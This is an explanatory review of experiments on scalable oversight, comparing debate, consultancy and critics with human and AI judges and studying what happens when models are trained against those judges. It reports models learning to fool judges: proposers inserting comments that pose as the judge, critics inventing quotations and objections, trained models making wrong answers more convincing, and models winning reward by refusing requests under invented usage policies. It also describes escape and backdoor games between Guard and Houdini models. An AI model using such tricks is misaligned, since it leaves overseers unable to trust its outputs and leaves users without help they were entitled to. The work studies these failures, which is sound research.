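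The lists of suggested questions didn't help. People who received them scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. In the first wave of participants, those with lists did slightly but significantly worse. This difference disappeared in the second wave, after the researchers added a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer and changed the instructions. The quality of the lists was part of the problem, because experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

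Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI output. They also averaged 73%, but their individual scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The people who saw the AI's answers mostly scored close to its 75%, as they would if they usually deferred to it. The AI may therefore have helped the weakest participants and held back the strongest, but the group without AI had only ten people, who were not randomly assigned to it.

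People became more confident in the AI's answer after researching it online, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Someone who confirms two true statements in an explanation may come to trust its false conclusion. But online research can also mislead people who haven't seen an AI answer, so measuring how much of the extra confidence came from the AI would require a comparison with people who did the research without seeing one.

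In both experiments, the people without extra help were using a form of open consultancy, because the model chose the answer it defended. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method made human judges more accurate than open consultancy with a modern frontier model. The debate experiments with people don't provide one, because they assigned the answers to be defended.

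## Can weaker AI models stand in for human judges?

AI judges make much larger experiments affordable. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by AI models. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used AI judges to save money and test changes faster, making about five million calls to language models in one study. Elasky and colleagues estimated in 2026 that debates on 976 programming problems cost $58 for one pair of models, excluding the cost of writing the programs.

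AI judges also let researchers repeat an experiment with one thing changed. Elasky and colleagues stored their debates and reran only the judging step, with a stronger judge or simpler instructions. The same test with people would need new judges each time.

### What the substitution assumes

In some experiments, the AI judge represents a future AI overseer rather than a human. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that human oversight will cost too much to apply to every action of a powerful model, so developers will hand most of it to cheaper AI judges. These judges will be less accurate than human oversight and usually weaker than the systems they oversee. An experiment with a weak AI judge tests this arrangement directly, provided the judge resembles the one developers will use.

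To apply the results to people, we must also assume that if one method helps AI judges more than another does, it will help people more too. The AI judges don't have to be as accurate as people.

AI judges could make an oversight method look worse or better than human judges would. Kenton and colleagues suspect that training has made AI models much better at answering questions directly than at judging debates, because user requests and benchmarks mostly require direct answers. If so, debate will look less useful with AI judges than it would be with people. But AI judges don't tire of reading, whereas Jain and colleagues suspected that many of their human raters ignored long arguments. A method that depends on careful reading may therefore look better with AI judges.

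### Nine tasks in 2024

Earlier debate experiments with AI judges had mostly used reading comprehension, with the text hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues wanted to know whether the results held for other kinds of disadvantage, so they used nine tasks with 128 two-option questions each:

- **Hidden text:** QuALITY, questions about Wikipedia articles (BoolQ), and a version of GPQA in which only the debaters saw an expert's explanation of the answer.
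- **No hidden text:** GPQA, MMLU, school mathematics (GSM8K), artificial logic problems (PrOntoQA), and questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods (TruthfulQA).
- **Images:** college-level questions that combine text and pictures (MMMU).

Gemini 1.5 Pro served as both debater and consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, all of which newer models have long since overtaken. Debate beat random-side consultancy on all three kinds of task. The comparison with direct labelling was less favourable:

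| Judge | Debate compared with direct labelling, hidden text | Debate compared with direct labelling, no hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the image questions, where debate made no significant difference.

On tasks where the text was hidden from the judge, every judge did best when it was given the text, so debate supplied only part of the missing information. For the tasks without hidden text, Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters. Debate therefore helped only slightly or not at all in the cases that best represented scalable oversight.

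The researchers also examined 12 logic problems on which Gemini 1.5 Pro, as judge, had chosen the wrong side. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, although the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. Better debating would not have helped much in these cases. Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict didn't help, and often made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning.

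More persuasive debaters led to slightly more accurate verdicts, but mainly when the text was hidden from the judge. On the other text tasks, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy changed little. The trend Khan and colleagues found on QuALITY may therefore not extend to tasks where the judge can see everything.

#### Open consultancy and a corrected result

Kenton and colleagues studied open consultancy by reusing existing conversations. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, then kept only the consultancies in which it had argued for the answer it now gave. They built an open version of debate the same way, treating the debater who defended that answer as having chosen it. The model chose the correct answer on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of image questions.

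In the first published results, weak judges did surprisingly badly with open consultancy. Roger, who had proposed the method, pointed out in an online discussion that on tasks without hidden text these judges would have scored higher by simply trusting the consultant. The researchers then checked their code and found that they had selected the conversations using the weak judge's own answer to each question instead of the consultant's. After the correction, weak judges using open consultancy were about as accurate as Gemini 1.5 Pro on its own, and more accurate than they were with open debate.

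Open debate kept one advantage. When the stronger model had chosen the wrong answer, judges were much more likely to reject it if an opponent had argued against it. However, they also rejected somewhat more right answers.

Roger did not count the first of these results against open consultancy, because the method is meant to reveal what a model believes and can't correct mistakes the model is unaware of. Kenton and colleagues replied that they were interested in the feedback a model would receive in training, for which the judge's verdict matters more than the consultant's accuracy. Roger most wanted an experiment that trained a consultant to be as convincing as possible, to see whether it would start arguing for answers it believed were wrong.

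### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues designed an experiment in which the judge sees the same problem and solution as the debaters, and no model has to defend an answer it rejects. One model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees with the solution. Each then makes two speeches without changing sides, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. If the solution is right and the critic agrees with it, both can win.

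The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The researchers also tested two shorter formats, one in which the judge saw only the solution and one in which the judge also saw the critic's opening statement. They used programming problems from CodeContests+ and puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, so tests or hidden grids determined whether a solution was correct.

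| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in macro-F1 points | Wrong solutions approved, as a share of all solutions (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% |
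| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% |

Debate produced significant gains in the first three pairs and none in the other two. With the simpler instructions, the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points, so the paper gives a range of 7 to 16 points.

In the pairs that gained, judges approved fewer wrong solutions without rejecting right ones more often. This changes the training signal more than the last column shows, because most solutions were right. About 26% of Qwen3.5-122B's programs were wrong, and its judge approved roughly 60% of these after a consultancy and 33% after a debate.

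The choice of baseline affects this pattern. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the solutions, it rejected many correct ones. Adding the critic's opening statement raised its approval rate by 33 percentage points for correct solutions and by 8.5 points for wrong ones. In that comparison, the critic mostly made an overly harsh judge more willing to approve.

### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps only when the judge checks what the critic says and the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

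#### The critic's advantage

A stronger problem-solver is not necessarily a useful critic. Qwen3.5-35B's solve rate on the programming problems was 13 percentage points higher than its judge's, the largest gap of the three code pairs, but debate brought no gain. The pair that gained 14 points from debate had a solve-rate gap of under nine points. All five debating models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this ability doesn't explain why debate helped one pair and not the other.

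The researchers therefore compared the critic's verdicts with those of a judge given only the solution. The critic was clearly more accurate than the judge in the three pairs that gained. It was less accurate in the gpt-oss pair, and only 0.7 macro-F1 points ahead in the smaller Qwen pair.

#### The judge's checking

One programming problem asks for a tree of *n* connected points, where the sizes of all the tree's branches add up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted any total of at least *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. When the judge had only the solution, it checked the program against the examples in the problem statement, found no error and approved it. In the debate, the critic pointed out the minimum. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, then came up with a new input that made the program fail.

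In another problem, however, the gpt-oss judge rejected a correct criticism. The program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer was 1. The critic identified zero as the failing input, although it got the program's output wrong. The judge then claimed in a table that the program had a special rule for zero. The program had no such rule, but the judge approved it with 99% confidence.

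Claude Opus reviewed a sample of the judges' correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had done any checking of its own. Judges in the three pairs that gained had checked in 78–100% of cases, depending on the format. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one. The Qwen3-4B judge's rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. These two judges apparently checked less because they had the critic's statement. No person has verified Claude Opus's classifications, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the exact rates.

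### Why one critique was enough

In the pairs that gained, a single critique was about as useful as a full debate. It was also cheaper, at about 2 cents per problem versus 6 cents for the larger Qwen pair, and 76 cents versus $1.55 for the Claude pair. These figures again exclude the cost of the solution.

The format probably explains this. The critic settled on its verdict before the speeches and couldn't change it, so it had already given the judge its conclusion and reasons in its opening statement. Later speeches could help only by exposing a bad critique or adding a better test, and they rarely did either. In one puzzle, the critic misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7, then repeated the mistake after the proposer quoted the correct row.

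Rebuttals made the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, more lenient but barely changed its error rate. They turned 104 of its rejections into approvals and 28 of its approvals into rejections.

Kenton and colleagues likewise found that three rounds of debate were no better than one. But nobody had trained the models in either experiment to debate. Trained debaters might make better use of a second speech, and a critic trained to face replies might make fewer false claims.

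### How well does the explanation hold up?

Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs of models. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either one matters alone. The three pairs that gained were also the most capable, and more capable models may be both better at classifying solutions and more likely to check claims.

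The paper's error counts also raise doubts about the role of checking. The table shows how often each judge and critic misclassified a solution.

| Debaters and judge | Judge, solution only | Critic | Judge, with one critique | Judge, after full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 22% | 11% | 11% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 37% | 22% | 20% | 19% |
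| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 17% | 20% | 18% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 25% | 24% | 23% | 22% |

In the three pairs that gained, the judge ended up about as accurate as the critic, and at most about three percentage points more accurate, despite the checking that the reviewer recorded. A judge who adopted the critic's verdict without reading the argument would have done nearly as well. This doesn't prove that judges copied the critic, because the two could have made different mistakes.

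The close match between the critic's advantage and the judge's gain therefore doesn't show whether the judge verified the critic's claims or simply believed them. If a judge scores *J* alone and about *K* with a critique, and the critic scores *K*, then in either case the judge's gain has to be about *K* − *J*, which is the critic's advantage. A developer can still measure the critic's advantage on a small set of labelled examples to predict whether critiques will help.

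The critic's lack of an advantage might also be enough to explain the two failures. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic made more errors than the judge did alone, so deferring to it would have made the judge less accurate. A better test of the checking condition would pair an accurate critic with a judge that doesn't check. Checking would probably matter most with a critic that has a reason to mislead, but the critics in this experiment were supposed to give their honest opinion.

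Changing the judge provides better evidence that the critic's advantage matters. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced Qwen3.5-35B as the judge of the same debates, the judge's macro-F1 score from seeing the solution alone rose from 0.661 to 0.801, while its score after a debate hardly changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's gain over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 with the new judge, and to 1.9, which was not statistically significant, when the instructions were also simplified. This fits the explanation that a critic adds less when the judge can already do the critic's job. But the new judge was also more capable in general, so the test doesn't separate classification ability from other abilities. Keeping the judge fixed and training only the critic to classify better would better isolate the effect of classification ability.

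The choice of tasks is another reason for caution. In the researchers' earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a collection of Python problems, the judge approved 90% of wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when it saw only the solution. The researchers blamed ambiguous instructions and faulty tests, and an AI-assisted review found at least one flaw in 57% of the 1,140 problems. Their explanation is plausible, but they got their positive results on other tasks after debate had failed on this one. Repeating the experiment with new tasks and new pairs of models would be a fairer test.

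### Do AI judges predict how people will do?

AI judges and people have responded similarly to one-sided arguments. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, people were much more accurate when a consultant argued for the truth than when it argued against it, and with debate their accuracy didn't fall as low as it did in the second case. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-7B showed the same pattern as judges, on claims about both COVID-19 and climate. Khan and colleagues also found that debate helped both people and AI judges when the text was hidden from them. In these cases, an experiment with AI judges would have correctly predicted which method was better for people.

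AI judges have predicted human results less well when some judges begin with false beliefs. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate made human judges more accurate overall, although about half began with a false general belief. The researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief in half of its trials and a true one in the rest, and debate did not improve its overall accuracy. In the false-belief trials, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. Without an assigned belief, Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after both consultancies and debates, but it had started far more accurate than the human participants.

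Results also differ between AI judges. Carro and colleagues' debates made GPT-5.2 more accurate and Gemma-3-4B much less accurate. A researcher who tested only one would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other, and neither model could have represented human judges in general.

AI judges that agree with people about the quality of an argument may still differ from them in other ways. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared the scores models and people gave to debate speeches. Some models agreed with individual human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, but strong models tended to give lower scores than people did. The scores measured the quality of the speeches, which a judge can recognise without knowing which side is right.

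The condition that a critic must be better than the judge may also hold for human judges, even where AI judges' scores do not carry over to them. McAleese and colleagues failed to help programmers with a critic that probably couldn't spot the bugs, and Jain and colleagues found that people gained little from the verdict of an AI less accurate than they were. Both results fit the condition, but neither study set out to test it. A direct test would measure how well people and AI judges could each judge the solutions alone, then give both the same critiques.

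## Does the improvement survive when a model is trained against the judge?

Most of the experiments so far scored judges on fixed outputs, but training changes a model's outputs in response to the judge's verdicts. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the attempts that the judge rewards more likely, so the model can learn to exploit any mistake the judge makes reliably. Suppose one output in a thousand uses a trick that always fools the judge. In a test on 1,000 fixed outputs, the trick causes only one error. But if each round of training doubles the odds that the model uses the trick, about half of its outputs will contain it after ten rounds.

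Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that a fixed test poorly predicted how a judge would perform as a source of reward in training. They taught small models to imitate the scores of a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b. Some reasoned before scoring and others scored immediately. The two kinds differed little in how closely they agreed with the larger judge on a fixed test set, but they differed greatly when used as sources of reward. Models trained with the non-reasoning judges earned rising scores from those judges and falling scores from the larger one.

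Models trained with the reasoning judges did very well with the larger judge by refusing the user's request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and then declaring the refusal appropriate. This also worked on GPT-4.1, which, as judge of a creative-writing benchmark, preferred a small Llama model's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A stronger judge is therefore a risky substitute for ground truth when experimenters measure the effects of training.

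### Wrong answers that became more convincing

The reward-hacking experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which students approved more of a model's programs after the model was trained, also included a reading task. A Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes, with access to the story, to decide which answer was right. The training reward came from a model of human judgement. One version of this reward model imitated people who had judged arguments in Khan and colleagues' debate experiment, and the other imitated votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two AI models.

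Both versions made people approve more of the model's answers, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The table shows how often people approved wrong outputs before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

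After the model was trained with the first reward, people's overall error rate on the reading task rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. People were still as careful as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

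The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and people found its invented evidence more believable. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so the students tended to test the code instead of reading it. Some of these programs then passed every test a student wrote. In one example, the student rejected the original model's program, which passed 58.3% of the benchmark's own tests, but accepted the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

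Wen and colleagues also trained a model with actual correctness as the reward. It became more accurate, and it misled people far less often when it was wrong. The misleading outputs therefore seem to have come from flaws in the other rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself. The judges had no AI help, so the experiment demonstrates the problem that an oversight method has to solve but doesn't test any solution.

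### How to run the test

To test an oversight method under training, experimenters freeze the judge and train the same starting model in three ways: with rewards from the judge alone, with rewards from the judge and the oversight method, and with the ground truth as the reward, which gives an approximate ceiling. In the first two runs, they use the ground truth only for measurement. During training, they record the reward, the share of correct outputs and how well the judge tells right outputs from wrong ones, using questions the model did not train on.

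Any of these measurements can mislead on its own, but together they help to distinguish several outcomes:

| Reward | True accuracy | Judge quality | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Holds steady | The model is learning the task |
| Rises | Stalls or falls | Falls | The model is learning to fool the judge |
| Falls or stays low | Rises | Falls | A critic is fooling the judge, but better answers still earn more reward |

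Experimenters should report both peak accuracy and accuracy late in training. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method whose accuracy rises high and then collapses is of little practical use.

### Debate training on mathematics problems

Early attempts to train debaters used QuALITY, assigned each debater a side, and tested whether judges became more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an improvement after previous attempts had failed to find a significant one. In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues instead tested whether debate makes the trained model itself better at the task.

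They used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, and set half aside for measurement. A model of roughly the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as both the proposer, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which wrote a critique of it. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did not see the private reasoning from either role. It voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder, so a six-to-two vote for the proposer gave them 0.75 and 0.25.

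The critic exists only to improve the training signal. Kenton and colleagues explain that developers would keep the proposer's first solution and discard the rest of the debate. The researchers are therefore willing to accept a lying critic, as long as the proposer's solutions get better.

#### What happened with and without a critic

With the judge alone, the reward rose throughout training. The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient steadily fell, and the proposer's accuracy peaked early and then declined. The proposer had learned to add comments posing as the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

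Such tricks seem to transfer easily between questions. The gap between the proposer's reward on its training questions and on new ones was small when the reward came from the AI judge, and much larger when it came from the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. A few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect a model's behaviour on many others.

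When the critic took part, the judge's correlation coefficient held steady for much longer, and accuracy reached a plateau instead of collapsing. Peak accuracy was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key as the reward. Using the unrounded figures, the share of the performance gap that debate recovered is:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

This percentage is uncertain because the researchers trained with the answer key only once. If the true ceiling were 75.9%, the lower bound they report, the same gain would be about 66% of the gap.

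The researchers also calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was higher than the baseline's. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, because it treats several solutions to the same question as independent evidence. They also chose each run's best step using the same data on which they measured its accuracy, which tends to inflate every peak. This may inflate debate's peak the most, because debate stayed near its best level for longer and so had more chances to get a high score by luck.

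Accuracy did not collapse, and this result is more convincing than the two-point gain at the peak. Kenton and colleagues also consider it more important. They saw similar behaviour in all four debate runs, which differed in the limit on the critique's length or the critic's instructions, and they compared these with three baseline runs.

#### A weaker judge

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so it probably could not solve the problems by itself. With this judge alone, the proposer learned to cheat faster. Adding a critique helped, and letting the proposer reply to it helped more. With both, the proposer became nearly as accurate as it did with the normal judge and a critique.

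The reply had made no difference in preliminary tests with the normal judge, so extra rounds may be worth adding only when the judge is struggling. This is a hopeful sign for supervising models much stronger than their judges, but the arguments were poor. The critic invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the proposer replied with accusations and capital letters. Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly why judgements improved despite this.

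#### The critic's advantage

The main experiment worked only after the researchers penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers think judge hacking is the default result of debate training unless something restrains the debaters.

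A word limit may also exclude useful criticism. A critic can explain the flaw in the file function in one sentence, but it may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error in a long proof. The limit also didn't make the critic honest. Its standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution, and by the end of training it rarely confirmed that a solution was correct. Critics with more adversarial instructions ended up behaving the same way.

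To find out whether the critic lacked ability, the researchers kept the proposer fixed and trained the critic with the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong, but it improved only slowly when it had to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's response to good arguments may therefore have held the critic back more than a lack of knowledge did, either because such arguments rarely changed the judge's verdicts or because the verdicts were too erratic to learn from.

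### Why similar experiments disagree

In the concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues on the easier MATH problems, the proposer became more accurate while the judge became worse. The debaters were copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

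The proposer could still improve because training depends on differences in reward. If a judge approves 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, it rejects nearly everything, but correct solutions still receive five times as much reward on average. A critic that fools the judge therefore does less damage than a proposer that fools it, as long as the judge still approves correct solutions more often than wrong ones. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic's dominance destroyed the proposer's accuracy, so developers can't rely on the proposer improving.

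Several differences between the experiments could explain the results:

- **Limits on the critic.** Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 150 words or fewer, while Wells and colleagues allowed several times that length. The uncapped runs at Google DeepMind also produced a critic that dominated the judge, so this is probably the main reason that judge quality held up in one experiment and not in the other.
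- **The strength of the judge.** Llama 3.1 8B is a weak judge, and the critic in the Google DeepMind experiment also bluffed more when the researchers weakened their judge. When Wells and colleagues used a judge as strong as the debaters, it came to reject correct solutions more gradually.
- **The difficulty of the task.** The Qwen model had largely mastered the MATH problems, so part of its improvement may have come from learning to work within the limit that the researchers put on its reasoning. Its accuracy rose even when the judge worked alone.

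Both teams ran tests that changed only the judge, and Kenton and colleagues also tried debates without a word limit. But neither study separates the effects of all three factors. Wells and colleagues reported only one run of each version and put more effort into the debate instructions than into the baseline instructions.

#### Selection as a substitute for training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried in 2026 to predict the effects of debate training without training anything. Its method, best-of-*n* selection, draws *n* solutions at random from a pool and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. In a pool of 50, the judge's favourite solution is the one selected with probability

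1 − (49/50)^*n*

This rises from 2% when *n* is 1 to 18% when *n* is 10. Raising *n* simulates stronger training pressure on the proposer. Selecting the critiques that lower the judge's score the most applies the same pressure to the critic.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 debated 28 questions, including programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and formal proofs, with a smaller Qwen model as the judge. Selecting solutions using the judge alone raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points but lowered it on the programming problems. Adding a critique reversed that drop. Adding the proposer's reply helped further on the programming problems and puzzles but hurt on the proofs. On the programming problems and puzzles, debate also did better than giving the proposer a comparable amount of extra thinking.

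Critiques selected for being the most damaging were not clearly more useful than an ordinary critique from a model that had only been instructed to criticise. A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's scores over extra critiques helped a great deal, but selecting the most damaging one usually added little. If this also holds in training, developers could avoid having to train a critic.

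Other evidence points the opposite way. In preliminary tests, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone, and concluded that the critic must learn alongside the proposer. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that critics that kept learning were more effective than fixed ones on tasks that included writing factual text and code.

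The length of training may explain the disagreement. Over many steps, a proposer can learn what a fixed critic misses, whereas selection from 50 solutions can only find tricks that some of them already contain. Selection also treats each question separately, so it can't reproduce a trick that spreads from one question to the next, as the proposer's impersonation of the judge did. Arcadia Alignment considers success in its test necessary but not sufficient for success in training.

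The test is also expensive, though cheaper than training a frontier model. Each question took about 52,500 calls to Claude and cost about $500, so 28 questions cost roughly $14,000. Wells and colleagues estimated that training their smaller model for 100 steps cost about $250.

#### A failure with a very small model

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models in a more elaborate form of debate. One model, the prover, breaks a claim about a QuALITY story into smaller claims. A second model, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true, and the prover then chooses one to break down further. In theory, this stops a dishonest prover from hiding an error in a claim too hard to check, but the models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative exchanges.

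Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the ideal play that the theory describes and the behaviour that training can reach. They argue that the small size of their models is not the whole explanation. But the models had only about a billion parameters, and the researchers updated the prover at most 20 times (once every five rounds, for up to 100 rounds), so the results are weak evidence about what larger models would learn.

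### A word game with a known score

Nobody has a complete list of an AI judge's blind spots, so *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a small test bed in which the researchers chose the judge's flaws themselves. In this simplified version of the party game Codenames, Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters learned to give a one-word clue that points to six good words and away from four bad ones. A program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it picks a bad one. The true score is the number of good words it picks.

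The judges are also short programs. A lazy judge ignores two of the good words, so it sometimes scores a clue too low. A negligent judge ignores two of the bad words, so it sometimes scores a clue too high. A biased judge looks at every word but underestimates how similar two of the bad words are to the clue.

The researchers compared three methods. In the first, the judge estimates the score without help. In the second, consultancy, the model lists the words it expects the guesser to pick from its clue, and the judge checks only those against the bad words. In the third, critiques, a second model points to a bad word that it says the guesser would pick before one of the listed words, and the judge checks only that comparison.

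The researchers also trained some models with an extra reward for fooling the judge, earned when the flawed judge scored a clue higher than a flawless judge would have. A method that still works with this reward is less likely to have succeeded by luck. The table shows the average true score over 4,096 new games. A model trained with a flawless judge working alone scored 3.29.

| Method | Negligent judge | Negligent judge, extra reward for fooling it | Biased judge | Biased judge, extra reward for fooling it |
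|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 2.78 | 1.73 | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Consultancy | 2.70 | 2.35 | 2.76 | 2.38 |
| Critiques | 2.95 | 2.87 | 2.60 | 2.40 |

When the negligent judge worked alone, the extra reward cut the true score by more than a point, while the judge's estimate fell only from 4.22 to 4.00. Critiques nearly eliminated the drop in true score, because the judge no longer had to search for bad words itself. They helped less when the judge was biased, because a biased judge can still get the final comparison wrong.

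The results for the lazy judge show why experimenters need to measure the model's performance as well as the judge's. With the extra reward, this judge's estimates went from 49% to 66% correct because the model's clues got worse and matched the judge's low estimates. The true score fell from 3.06 to 2.71.

Critiques also had an advantage here that they lack in real debates, because a critic couldn't win with an exaggerated or invented objection, which was the critics' main tactic in the mathematics experiments. A critic could only name a bad word, and the most damaging word it could name was the one that determined the true score. One reader of the study suggested adding neutral words that a critic could pass off as bad to a judge with time to check only a few words.

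## How can oversight be evaluated when nobody can check the answer?

In all the tests so far, somebody knew the answer. An expert had worked it out, a program could check it, or the experimenters had planted the flaw themselves. For the work that most needs oversight, nobody has such an answer. A specialist can explain why the file function lets in "/safedir-private", but AI systems may one day write software with flaws that no specialist could find. Experimenters could not count how many of those flaws a critic had helped people catch. Developers would have to extrapolate from tasks that people can check, or rely on partial information about tasks that they can't.

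### Extrapolating from weaker systems

The simplest way to extrapolate is with a trend line, as in the plots of agent score difference against an AI system's capability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) fitted separate lines for the overseer and the system it oversees. Language models played four games in which one player, the Guard, tries to stop the other, the Houdini, from escaping its control. Each model received one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. These ratings work like those of Khan and colleagues' debaters, so a Guard rated 400 points below its Houdini wins about 9% of games. The paper then compared the ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating.

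| Game | The Guard's task | Change as models became more capable | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guards improved, Houdinis did not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which of six players is secretly eliminating the others | Both improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction that the Houdini added to a program | Both improved, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
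| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Guards improved, Houdinis barely changed | 9.4% |

The last column refers to nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Nobody ran such a chain. The researchers calculated its chance of success from the fitted lines, for a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance is:

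*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

where each *p* is the Guard's chance of winning at that step. The researchers chose the number of steps, *n*, that gives the best overall chance.

Adding steps narrows the gap at each step but creates more chances to fail. Suppose that both ratings rise point for point with general ability, and that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability. Against a Houdini 400 points more capable, the Guard wins half the time. With one model in between, each Guard wins 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, the chance that all succeed falls to 52%. If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, adding one model in between lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

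The 51.7% result for debate is barely better than chance, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. The estimates generally fall further as the final system becomes more capable, and the one for debate levels off at about 50%.

#### What the trend lines assume

The estimates depend on the fitted lines staying straight. Engels and colleagues expected ratings to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play a game, then rise, then level off once it has mastered the game. They saw this pattern in a simple counting game, where ratings stopped rising after models found the winning strategy. For the four oversight games, they assumed that neither side would level off. The true chance of successful oversight is lower than estimated if Guards level off first, and higher if Houdinis do.

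Multiplying the chances also treats the steps as independent, although a mistake at one step could affect the next. Catching a backdoor in one program doesn't make the model that wrote it a reliable overseer, yet the calculation assumes that a Houdini becomes trustworthy once a Guard has beaten it.

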